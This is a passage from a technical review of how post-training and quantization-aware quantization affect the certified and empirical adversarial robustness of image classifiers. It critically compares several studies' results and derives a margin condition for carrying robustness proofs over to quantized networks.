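| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% / 98.22% | 96.14% / 81.12% | 93.45% / 56.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% / 93.40% | 96.24% / 74.28% | 88.25% / 15.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 62.83% | 67.18% / 31.25% | 68.28% / 17.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 45.35% / 12.11% | 42.18% / 1.12% |

At face value, this is the strongest evidence that PTQ destroys verified robustness. The loss also differs in kind from the one Giacobbe and colleagues found, which came mostly from ordinary errors. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the int8 network misclassified 11.75% of the test images, but certified accuracy fell by 78.17 points. So for at least 66% of all test images, the network still gave the right answer but the verifier could no longer prove it robust. The same calculation at ε = 0.1 gives at least 35%.

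Xu and Singh don't report how many counterexamples or timeouts there were for these networks, so the certified figures alone don't show whether the networks became less robust or only harder to verify. But standard accuracy, which is measured without a verifier, fell by 6 to 11 points at int8, so something damaged the networks themselves.

### Half precision should have been nearly harmless

The results in the fp16 column are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy fell by 12 points and certified accuracy halved. An fp16 number has 11 significant bits, so rounding changes a value by at most about 0.05%, unless it is too large for the format (above 65,504) or extremely close to zero. The int8 network also classified slightly more images correctly than the fp16 one. One would expect it to do worse, because for weights between −1 and 1 the largest int8 rounding error is about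 16 times the largest fp16 error.

Xu and Singh's pruning results make the problem plainer, because deleting half of a network's weights ought to do more damage than changing the values by 0.05%, and their paper reports the opposite. When they pruned the SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by setting the smallest half of the weights in every layer to zero, standard accuracy fell from 52.38% to 51.65% and certified accuracy from 35.13% to 34.52%. The 0.05% change lowered certified accuracy to 12.11%.

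Results for other networks are similar. In an appendix, Xu and Singh test a deeper network, ResNet-18, trained with SABR on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Rounding it to int8 reduced standard accuracy from 32.45% to 29.34% and certified accuracy from 18.67% to 16.45%. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 41.23% at int8, more than twice that of the smaller network in the main experiment. Xu and Singh used an incomplete verifier for these larger networks, which should if anything have lowered the certified accuracy.

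Ordinary networks also tolerate 8-bit PTQ better than this. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), simulated int8 quantization changed the prediction for only 2 of 400 unperturbed inputs. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) searched for a fragile network and found a ResNet-18 that lost about 24 points of accuracy under one quantization policy but only about 1 point under another. An ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy stayed between 87.68% and 87.92% under all three policies in the comparison. Certified training might happen to produce fragile networks, but that would not explain the damage at half precision.

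The most likely explanation is a fault in the conversion or the evaluation. The CNN uses batch normalization, which rescales activations using stored averages, and mistakes in converting those averages can reduce accuracy at any precision. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't give a cause.

### What was rounded, and what was verified?

Xu and Singh describe quantization as reducing the precision of weights and activations, but their formulas round only weights. Their use of the verifier α,β-CROWN also suggests that they did not round activations. According to MathWorks, which distributes an interface to it, α,β-CROWN is complete for networks whose only non-linear parts are piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. A network with rounded weights stored as floating-point numbers still fits that description. Rounding the activations would add a step function to every layer,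 and the verifier would need special rules to bound it.

If only the weights were rounded, the certified accuracies don't apply to the integer arithmetic of a real device. The collapse would also be even harder to explain, because the network would be no harder to bound than any other ReLU network of its size. If the activations were rounded too, loose bounds could explain many of the missing proofs, but not the fall in standard accuracy.

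The printed formula for PTQ contains an error. It subtracts the zero-point, which is defined in grid steps, from the weight before converting the weight to grid steps. For weights from −1 to 1 and integers from −128 to 127, the zero-point is −0.5. A weight of 0.9 then becomes (0.9 + 0.5) × 127.5 = 178.5, which clips to 127 and dequantizes to about 0.5. Every weight above 0.5 would clip to the same value. If the code contains the same error, it could ruin an int8 network, but it would not affect fp16.

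The "before" and "after" figures may also not refer to the same networks. Xu and Singh say that all their results are averages over three training runs, and at 8/255 they give standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.94 points for SABR's two accuracies. Yet in three of the four settings, their full-precision SABR figures match Müller and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal, and in the fourth they differ by at most 0.03 points. Separate training runs are very unlikely to agree this closely by chance. Even Müller and colleagues' own second set of CIFAR-10 figures, in an appendix, differs from their first by up to 0.38 points.

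The full-precision figures may come from Müller and colleagues' earlier paper, and the quantized figures from networks that Xu and Singh trained with different settings. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues trained for 160 or 180 passes through the data and raised ε over 80 of them. Xu and Singh trained for 100 passes and introduced the certified loss within the first 500 batches. Part of the apparent drop in robustness from quantization could therefore come from the difference in training.

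Elsewhere, the paper lists a certified accuracy of 95.73% and a standard accuracy of 94.85% for the SABR network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 after 70% structured pruning. This is impossible, because certified accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. The paper is a June 2025 preprint marked as under review, and no revised version or code seems to have followed.

The test would be easy to repeat. The repository *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* contains 145 networks from a 2026 study of certified training based on interval bounds, all with verified accuracies. Anyone could quantize them with a standard toolkit and first check their standard accuracy, which needs no verifier. Until someone does, the int8 figures for SABR are weak evidence about PTQ in general.

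### Intervals over rounded values

The alternative is to anticipate the rounding during training. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues do this with quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), which combines interval training with quantization-aware training (QAT). Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues compute an interval for each neuron's sum as before, then apply the device's own rounding and clipping to both ends:

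$$\underline{y} = \text{clamp}\big(\lfloor M(\mu' - r')\rfloor;\ 0,\ 2^N-1\big), \qquad \overline{y} = \text{clamp}\big(\lfloor M(\mu' + r')\rfloor;\ 0,\ 2^N-1\big),$$

where $M$ rescales the sum, $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down and $N$ is the number of bits in the output. This is valid because rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers.

Suppose a neuron has one input between 3 and 5, a weight of 3, a bias of 2 and $M = 1/4$. The sum lies between 11 and 17, and multiplying by $M$ gives a range of 2.75 to 4.25. The device rounds 11/4 down to 2, so the correct interval runs from 2 to 4, which is what QA-IBP computes. Ordinary interval bounds leave out the rounding and would exclude an output of 2.

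For each wrong class, the loss adds the amount by which that class's upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound. To get a gradient, QA-IBP treats each rounding step as having a slope of 1, as is usual in QAT.

Lechner and colleagues use the same intervals in a complete verifier. If the bounds for a region don't prove robustness, the verifier runs a gradient attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the region in half along its widest coordinate and checks each half. This process must end because a quantized network has finitely many possible inputs, and the intervals give exact scores for a region containing a single input. With real numbers, the splitting could go on forever. The verifier runs entirely on graphics processors, unlike the solver-based verifiers for quantized networks.

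The cutting contributed little. With 20 seconds per image, the verifier left 3.47% of MNIST images undecided at a distance of four grey levels, compared with 3.51% when it used only the bounds and the attack. The verifier's success was mostly due to the training, which produced networks that simple bounds could verify.

| 8-bit QA-IBP network | Standard accuracy | Certified, one grey level | Certified, four grey levels |
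|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

For comparison, Lechner and colleagues cite the earlier bit-vector verifier, which reached 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST at four grey levels. Those networks were smaller, used 6 bits and had no certified training, and the verifier ran out of time on many of their images. Lechner and colleagues include no comparison with PTQ, such as a network trained with interval bounds in full precision and then rounded, so their results show that a certified 8-bit network is possible but not that the rounding had to be part of the training.

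Training on CIFAR-10 had a problem that full-precision training doesn't have. With weak weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the intervals inside the network grew until their ends were clipped to the smallest and largest values that 8 bits allow, even though the activations for the image itself stayed within range. A clipped value doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so its gradient is zero, and training could not narrow the intervals again. The network learned to classify, but none of its predictions could be proved robust. Strong weight decay prevented the clipping but severely reduced accuracy.

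### Training against the worst change in the weights

CACTUS doesn't simulate a particular grid. It averages the standard and certified losses over the original network and compressed versions of it, with SABR supplying the certified part. For quantization, Xu and Singh replace the rounded network with the worst one nearby:

$$\max_{|\Delta_i| \le \eta}\ \big[L_{\text{std}}(\theta+\Delta) + L_{\text{cert}}(\theta+\Delta)\big],$$

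where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\Delta$ changes each weight by at most $\eta$. If half a grid step, the most that rounding can move a weight, is no more than $\eta$, the rounded network is one of the candidates, and its loss can't exceed the maximum. Training that lowers the maximum therefore also protects every grid that is fine enough.

Xu and Singh prove this for the exact maximum, but they search for it with gradients and may find a value that is too low. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the networks they trained. Bounding the effect of every permitted change would avoid this problem, and auto_LiRPA, a software library for bound propagation, can train networks on such bounds. The theorem also covers only weights, not rounded activations.

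Xu and Singh chose a surprisingly large radius, η = 0.25. For weights between −1 and 1, an 8-bit grid has a step of 2/255, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004. The radius is about 64 times that, enough to cover rounding to a grid with only five points: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their experiment with different radii, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, suggests why they needed such a large radius.

| Radius η | Full precision | fp16 | int8 |
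|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.47% / 36.27% | 45.17% / 28.45% | 42.36% / 16.72% |
| 0.25 | 51.27% / 32.65% | 48.16% / 31.89% | 49.38% / 28.81% |
| 0.5 | 50.87% / 28.50% | 48.24% / 28.14% | 46.29% / 27.86% |
| 1 | 21.25% / 15.42% | 20.45% / 16.72% | 19.66% / 15.89% |

Even η = 0.1 is about 25 times the expected rounding error of 0.004, but the network trained with it lost more than half of its certified accuracy at int8. Either the gradient search found changes much milder than the worst case, or the conversion altered the weights far more than 8-bit rounding should. The second explanation would fit the odd fp16 results. The radius might also be relative to the size of each layer's weights, which would make the comparison with 0.004 invalid. A true worst-case change of 0.25 in every weight would probably ruin a network like this one, since most weights in large layers are much smaller than that.

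### What preparation gains and costs

Xu and Singh compared the int8 versions of all three kinds of network, using their own reproduction of QA-IBP.

| Data set and ε | SABR, int8 | QA-IBP, int8 | CACTUS, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93.45% / 56.14% | 99.12% / 95.21% | 98.45% / 95.62% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.25% / 15.23% | 95.67% / 91.24% | 96.07% / 92.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28% / 17.86% | 64.47% / 56.90% | 71.24% / 58.33% |
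| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.18% / 1.12% | 32.57% / 20.75% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

Both prepared networks lost less than 4 percentage points of certified accuracy in every setting when quantized from full precision to int8. The preparation somewhat reduced their full-precision accuracy, as the next table shows.

| Data set and ε | SABR, full precision | QA-IBP, full precision | CACTUS, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
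| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.02% / 98.34% | 99.15% / 98.16% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% / 93.40% | 97.25% / 92.13% | 98.14% / 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 62.83% | 71.25% / 58.26% | 75.78% / 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 36.78% / 22.53% | 51.27% / 32.65% |

The drop was small on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, CACTUS lost between 1 and 3.5 points on either measure, and QA-IBP lost as much as 15.6 points of standard accuracy. Much of QA-IBP's drop probably comes from its use of intervals over the full region, which SABR was designed to avoid, rather than from the simulated rounding. Training on CIFAR-10 also took longer, at 312 minutes for QA-IBP and 365 for CACTUS, compared with 296 for SABR.

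Xu and Singh's reproduction of QA-IBP produced an int8 network for CIFAR-10 with 64.47% standard accuracy and 56.90% certified accuracy at two grey levels. Lechner and colleagues, who invented the method, could not get beyond 34.1% certified accuracy at one grey level, and reported that larger networks ended up with high accuracy and no robustness. It is unclear why the reproduction did better. Xu and Singh may have used better settings, or their version may not model the clipping that caused Lechner and colleagues' difficulties.

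The estimated benefit of preparing a network for quantization depends mostly on how far one trusts the SABR baseline. In the main experiment, CACTUS beat unprepared SABR at int8 by 28 to 77 points of certified accuracy. With ResNet-18, where the baseline did not collapse, CACTUS led by 3.55 points on CIFAR-10 (44.78% against 41.23%) and 0.89 points on TinyImageNet (17.34% against 16.45%). These smaller gains are a more plausible benefit of preparing for 8-bit rounding.

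The comparison with QA-IBP also lacks a control network trained with full-region intervals but no simulated rounding, then rounded to int8. Such a network might keep most of its verified robustness after PTQ. Müller and colleagues found that after interval training on CIFAR-10, only 1.18% of ReLU neurons could switch between zero and a positive output within the region, compared with 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after training on attacks. With so few neurons near their switching point, small changes to the weights should rarely invalidate a proof. The closest example to this control is the Eclipse Aidge network, which was trained with full-region intervals and no preparation for rounding. Most of its proofs still held after rounding.

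## Attack studies of networks retrained for low precision

Much of the research on quantization and robustness uses attacks rather than a verifier. Researchers train a network for low precision, attack it and report how often it still gives the right answer. These studies provide little direct evidence on whether quantization alone weakens robustness, because retraining changes the weights as well as the precision.

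Surviving an attack also doesn't prove that a network is robust. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after one particular search for counterexamples. Because that search can miss some, this accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's real robustness.

These studies also contradict each other. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, trace the conflict to whether each study includes training for robustness and, if so, at which stage of quantization.

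### Why binary networks looked robust

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested the most extreme form of quantization by training digit classifiers from scratch with hidden-layer weights and activations of only 1 or −1. They attacked these classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient (the slope of the network's error) once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error.

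The table gives accuracy under attack for their largest networks. For the last column, they trained a substitute network to imitate the target's outputs and built the attack on the substitute.

| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.2 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with a learned scaling factor | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

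The plain binary network's 78% accuracy under a direct attack at ε = 0.3 is far higher than the full-precision network's, but it overstates the binary network's robustness. The transferred attack, which doesn't use the binary network's weights, cut its accuracy to 39%, and an attacker who knows those weights could use the same images. This is the usual sign of gradient masking, in which a network has counterexamples nearby but its gradient doesn't lead to them.

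The third network has the same bit-width but no such advantage. It differs only in a small learned factor that shrinks the hidden-layer activations. Without that factor, the binary network's class scores were about four times as large. Galloway and colleagues suspect that these large scores hid the gradient.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, show how this happens and how to undo it. An attack usually turns the class scores into probabilities $p$ before computing the error. If we first multiply every score by a positive number $\beta$, the gradient with respect to the input is

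$$\nabla_x \ell = \beta\,(p-y)^{T} J,$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $J$ records how each score changes with each pixel. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 20. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong class has a probability of about two billionths, so $p-y$ is almost zero and rounding errors can swamp the gradient. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lead is 2, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is several million times larger. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so the network's predictions are the same.

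On CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ajanthan ran ordinary projected gradient descent with 20 restarts and ε = 8 grey levels. The attack reduced a full-precision VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to 0% accuracy, but a version trained with binary weights kept 38.49%, and one with binary weights and activations kept 59.26%. After they rescaled the scores, the attack succeeded almost every time on the binary networks.

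Galloway and colleagues also tried choosing the binary weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. After 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the class, one such network still had 71% accuracy, while almost all the full-precision networks had 0%. After 1,000 steps its accuracy was 38%, so the 71% was partly due to stopping the search early. The random weights also change the gradient at every step, which misleads the attack. Ordinary quantization has no such randomness, so this result has little bearing on a fixed integer network.

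The fairest comparison is between networks that both had adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the largest scaled binary network had 85.6% accuracy and its full-precision counterpart had 85%. With a quarter as many filters, the binary network had 67% and the full-precision network 80%. At least under this weak attack, training for one bit made no clear difference to the large network's accuracy but lowered the small one's.

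### Thresholds learned during adversarial training

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed quantization as a defence. They rounded only the activations, to between 1 and 3 bits, after passing them through the tanh function. Adversarial training adjusted both the weights and the thresholds between quantization levels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations kept 79.83% accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.031, compared with 48.70% for the full-precision version, which was also adversarially trained.

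Several of their own results point to gradient masking:

- FGSM reduced the 2-bit network's accuracy to 76.37%, further than projected gradient descent did. An attack with several steps should be at least as strong as one with a single step.
- The 1-bit network kept 77.62% under direct attack but only 49.18% on images made to fool a separate full-precision VGG-16.
- An attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, fooled the full-precision network 81.75% of the time and the quantized ones never. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the rounding, which prevents ZOO from estimating the gradient. That explains why the search failed, but it doesn't show that there was nothing to find.

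The Carlini–Wagner attack also failed on every adversarially trained network, including the full-precision one. But projected gradient descent cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 48.70%, so the Carlini–Wagner result reflects how the attack was run more than it reflects the defence.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations and fixed thresholds. They also tried ReLU6, a ReLU with its output capped at 6.

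| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Standard accuracy | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Only the tanh network did better under direct attack than under transferred attack, so Lin and colleagues attribute the masking mainly to tanh. The ReLU6 network showed no masking. It kept 62% of its standard accuracy under direct attack, compared with 61% for the full-precision network, so quantizing to 2 bits during training had little effect beyond lowering standard accuracy.

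### Attacks that avoid the problem

Besides large scores, the zero slope of rounded activations causes gradient masking. Attackers can get around this by treating the slope as 1, as in quantization-aware training (QAT), or by using a search that works on a jagged surface.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compares such attacks on separate CIFAR-10 networks trained at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The table gives accuracy under attack for networks with quantized weights and activations. BIM is a multi-step version of FGSM. SPSA, like ZOO, uses only the network's outputs, but it estimates the gradient in a way that suits noisy functions.

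| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

ZOO estimates a slope by comparing the outputs for two inputs that differ very slightly in one pixel. In a network with rounded activations, the two outputs are often identical, which gives a slope of zero. If one input crosses a rounding threshold, the estimated slope is very large. Both estimates are poor guides for the attack. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, the output no longer moved in steps, and ZOO succeeded every time at every bit-width.

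At 1 bit, with perturbations limited to about 8 grey levels, accuracy was 66% under BIM but only 16% under SPSA. A study that used only BIM would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 50 percentage points. At 2 and 4 bits, BIM worked as well as on the full-precision network, and training for low precision neither helped nor hurt robustness. But even the full-precision network had almost no robustness to perturbations of this size, so the experiment could hardly have revealed any harm.

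An exact search would remove the doubt about gradients. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) proposes one for binary networks, based on mixed-integer programming. Bernhard and colleagues report that this attack works well on MNIST but takes too much computation for large networks.

### Transfer between bit-widths

Bernhard and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly between their networks. Only 31% of the FGSM images that fooled the full-precision CIFAR-10 network also fooled all four quantized networks. They offer two explanations. One is that rounding filters out the perturbation, as Duncan and colleagues later suggested for their own networks. The other is that the gradients of networks with different bit-widths point in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarity close to zero.

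Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately and did not test how well attacks transfer between two full-precision networks from separate runs, so some of the poor transfer may come from the separate training rather than the precision. The 8-bit copies in Rehman and Shafique's EEG experiment, which were not retrained, offered almost no protection against transferred attacks. Bernhard and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to how a network produced by post-training quantization (PTQ) would respond to attacks on its original.

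### How a small change grows from layer to layer

Lin and colleagues' main contribution is an explanation of why rounding inside a network might weaken it, even though rounding the input image can remove an attack. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others. Lin and colleagues compared the first layer's activations for original and attacked images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together when ε was small, but pushed them further apart when ε exceeded 3 grey levels.
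2. Each layer can multiply a change by up to its Lipschitz constant, and the constant for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 1.3 could multiply a change by almost 14.
3. A change that is tiny in the image can therefore be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding makes it larger still. Lin and colleagues measured this growth in VGG-16 and found it more severe with fewer bits.
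4. If no layer has a constant above 1, the change stays small, and rounding is more likely to remove it.

To keep the constants low, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\lVert W_l^{T}W_l - I\big\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. A matrix with $W^{T}W = I$ preserves the length of every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

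Weight errors can grow in the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) both measure this risk by the norm of the weight error $\Delta W$. Rounding a layer's weights changes its output for an input $x$ by at most $\lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, and later layers can amplify the difference. This part of the argument doesn't depend on retraining, so it applies directly to PTQ.

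Lin and colleagues tested the penalty on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. They trained a version at each bit-width, quantizing only the activations. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation of 8 grey levels.

| Activation bits | Ordinary training | With the penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% / 39.3% | 95.9% / 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% / 30.2% | 95.8% / 51.8% |
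| 4 | 93.9% / 19.0% | 95.8% / 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% / 14.1% | 95.6% / 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% / 8.5% | 95.6% / 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% / 9.0% | 95.8% / 51.3% |

At 5 bits, the ordinary network's standard accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. The single step succeeded more often on the quantized network, but this doesn't show that more images had a counterexample. Under projected gradient descent at the same distance, the ordinary full-precision network's accuracy was just 1%, so it had almost no robustness to lose.

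The same caution applies to the gains from the penalty. At full precision, the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 points, and quantization added at most 2.7 more. With a slightly stronger penalty and 1-bit activations, the network's accuracy was 53% under FGSM but only 4% under projected gradient descent.

Lin and colleagues did check for masking with transferred attacks. These did less damage than direct projected gradient descent, so there is no sign of masking like that in the tanh network. But their claim that the method consistently improves resistance to transferred attacks conflicts with their CIFAR-10 results. On images altered by up to 8 grey levels with projected gradient descent to fool a VGG-16, the ordinary full-precision network had 64% accuracy and the network with the penalty and 1-bit activations had 50%.

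### The same network with and without retraining

None of these experiments compares PTQ with QAT. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* does, using projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

| Training and quantization | No attack | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full precision | 79.28% | 8.02% | 3.21% |
| Ordinary, QAT | 74.92% | 58.63% | 52.64% |
| Ordinary, PTQ | 71.77% | 15.53% | 8.32% |
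| Adversarial, full precision | 78.25% | 75.3% | 74.53% |
| Adversarial, QAT | 71.83% | 69.27% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial, PTQ | 65.29% | 63.46% | 62.85% |

With ordinary training, QAT seems to help a lot, giving 52.64% accuracy under attack at the larger distance, compared with 8.32% for PTQ. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation than real robustness. Bernhard and colleagues' 2- and 4-bit networks, which also had ordinary low-precision training, kept only 6% accuracy under a similar attack that treated each rounding step as having a slope of 1. Testing the QAT network with a transferred or gradient-free attack would help show whether its robustness is real.

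With adversarial training, the QAT network was 5.75 points more accurate than the PTQ network under attack at the larger distance, but it was already 6.54 points ahead without an attack. All three adversarially trained networks kept between 95% and 96% of their standard accuracy under that attack. Quantizing with PTQ therefore lost more correct answers than QAT did, but the attack did no extra damage to the PTQ network. Similarly, most of the robustness lost by the 6-bit digit classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues verified came from lower standard accuracy.

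Even so, the attack may have been weak. In experiments by Rakin and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, adversarially trained full-precision networks kept only about 50% accuracy at about the same distance, compared with 74.53% here. The results also give one figure per method and no bit-width, so they don't show at what precision retraining starts to matter.

The same paper compares the methods under adversarial patches, which don't rely on many small changes that rounding could erase. With ordinary training, an 8-by-8-pixel patch succeeded 88.17% of the time on the full-precision network, 85.24% on the PTQ network and 81.56% on the QAT network. After training on images with patches, the rates were 40.39%, 45.44% and 40.56%. In both cases, retraining for low precision lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 points compared with PTQ, much less than training on patches did.

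When the patches came from a 32-bit network, low precision weakened them more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports success rates above 70% even at 2 bits, but on ImageNet one patch setting's success rate fell from 98.08% on a full-precision ResNet-34 to 64.91% at 5 bits, 59.97% at 4 and 52.25% at 2, all with QAT. For two transformer classifiers quantized to 8 bits with PTQ, the rates fell from between 90% and 94% to between 61% and 65%, a surprisingly large drop for 8-bit rounding and a conspicuous patch. An attacker with the quantized network could make a new patch for it, so these figures don't measure its robustness.

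### Natural corruption

Noise, blur and poor contrast also change a network's input, but they are not chosen to cause errors. Results on such images measure average reliability, whereas local robustness depends on the worst case.

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested PTQ on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, with weights rounded to 4 bits and activations not quantized. For DeiT-s, a small image transformer, accuracy fell from 79.85% to 78.94% on ordinary photographs and from 39.46% to 33.84% on those with the most severe loss of contrast. The network therefore lost about 1% of its correct answers on ordinary photographs and 14% on the low-contrast ones. On three kinds of severe noise, accuracy fell by about 4 points. These corruptions are among the hardest in the set, so the average loss may be smaller.

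ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost only 0.15 points on severe impulse noise. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit rounding, because the procedure evidently left most of ResNet-50's weights in full precision. Quantization shrank its file only from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes, compared with 84.17 to 26.16 for DeiT-s.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues then froze the quantized networks and trained a small correction to the last layer, using only uncorrupted images. This recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points that DeiT-s had lost on low-contrast photographs. On ResNet-50 it added 7.37 points under impulse noise, about 50 times the loss from quantization. Most of that gain can't come from repairing rounding damage, and the same training might have improved the full-precision network too.

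## Bounding the difference between the two networks

None of the experiments so far extends a proof about the original network to its quantized copy. An engineer can do this by bounding how much quantization can change the network's scores. If the correct class's lead is larger than any loss rounding could cause, the original proof also covers the copy.

### The margin condition

Let $f_i(x)$ be the full-precision network's score for class $i$ and $q_i(x)$ the quantized network's. Suppose the correct class $c$ leads every other class by at least $m$ throughout a region, so that $m$ is the margin there. Suppose also that no score differs between the two networks by more than $d$ anywhere in the region. Then for every input $x$ in the region and every other class $j$,

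$$\begin{aligned} q_c(x) - q_j(x) &\ge (f_c(x) - d) - (f_j(x) + d) \\ &= f_c(x) - f_j(x) - 2d \ \ge\ m - 2d. \end{aligned}$$

If $m > 2d$, the lead stays positive, so the quantized network also predicts $c$ everywhere in the region.

With a margin of 0.8 and $d = 0.3$, the quantized network's lead is at least 0.2, so the guarantee survives. With $d = 0.5$, the lower bound on the lead is −0.2, which doesn't settle whether the guarantee survives. The class changes only if the correct score falls and a rival's score rises by nearly the full $d$ at an input where the margin is already small.

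The factor of 2 is often pessimistic, because rounding may move two scores in the same direction. In the toy network, for example, 4-bit rounding changes the first class's score by at most 0.18 and the second's by at most 0.07 over all possible inputs. (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen derive these bounds and truncate them to two decimals; here they are rounded up.) Around the input (0.9, 0), with ε = 0.05, the first class leads by at least 0.125, which is far below 2 × 0.18, so the condition fails. But the second hidden neuron cancels when we subtract the scores, and rounding lowers the first hidden neuron by at most 0.08. The lead therefore stays above 0.04 after rounding, so the rounded network is robust there. Bounding the change in the lead directly, instead of the change in each score, can prove robustness in cases where the simple condition fails.

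### When the device rounds the input too

The bound $d$ must compare the two networks on the same original input, so it has to include the effect of any rounding of that input. Alternatively, we can account for the rounding separately. If the input grid has step $s$, rounding moves each coordinate by up to $s/2$, so an input within $\varepsilon$ of the test image can end up as far as $\varepsilon + s/2$ away. The margin must then hold over this larger region.

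The extra distance can be zero for 8-bit images on an 8-bit input grid, because the pixels already lie on the grid. Mistry and colleagues used a grid of 1/16 for some of their digit networks, where half a step is about 8 grey levels. To cover perturbations of 2 grey levels on the device, the original network's margin would have to hold for perturbations of up to about 10 grey levels.

A mismatch in scaling has a similar effect. In *QEBVerif*, the original network divides each pixel by 255, while the quantized network's fixed-point format effectively divides it by 256. A white pixel is therefore 1 in the original network and about 0.996 in the quantized one, before any weights are rounded.

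### Which guarantees survive

The condition implies that inputs verified by a wide margin keep their guarantee, while those near the limit may lose it. This fits the replay experiment by Duncan and colleagues, in which the 8-bit network lost a smaller share of the digits that had passed the hardest test than of those that had passed an easier one.

The condition also suggests that quantization will often reduce the distance a guarantee covers before removing the guarantee entirely. As ε grows, the region includes more inputs, so $m$ can only fall and $d$ can only rise. A network proved robust at one distance may fail the condition there but satisfy it at a smaller distance, as long as the lead at the unperturbed input exceeds $2d$.

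To use the condition, an engineer needs to know how large the margin is, but a verdict of "robust" shows only that it is positive. Bound propagation already gives a lower bound on the margin. With a complete verifier, the engineer can check whether the margin always exceeds $2d$, instead of zero as in the usual query.

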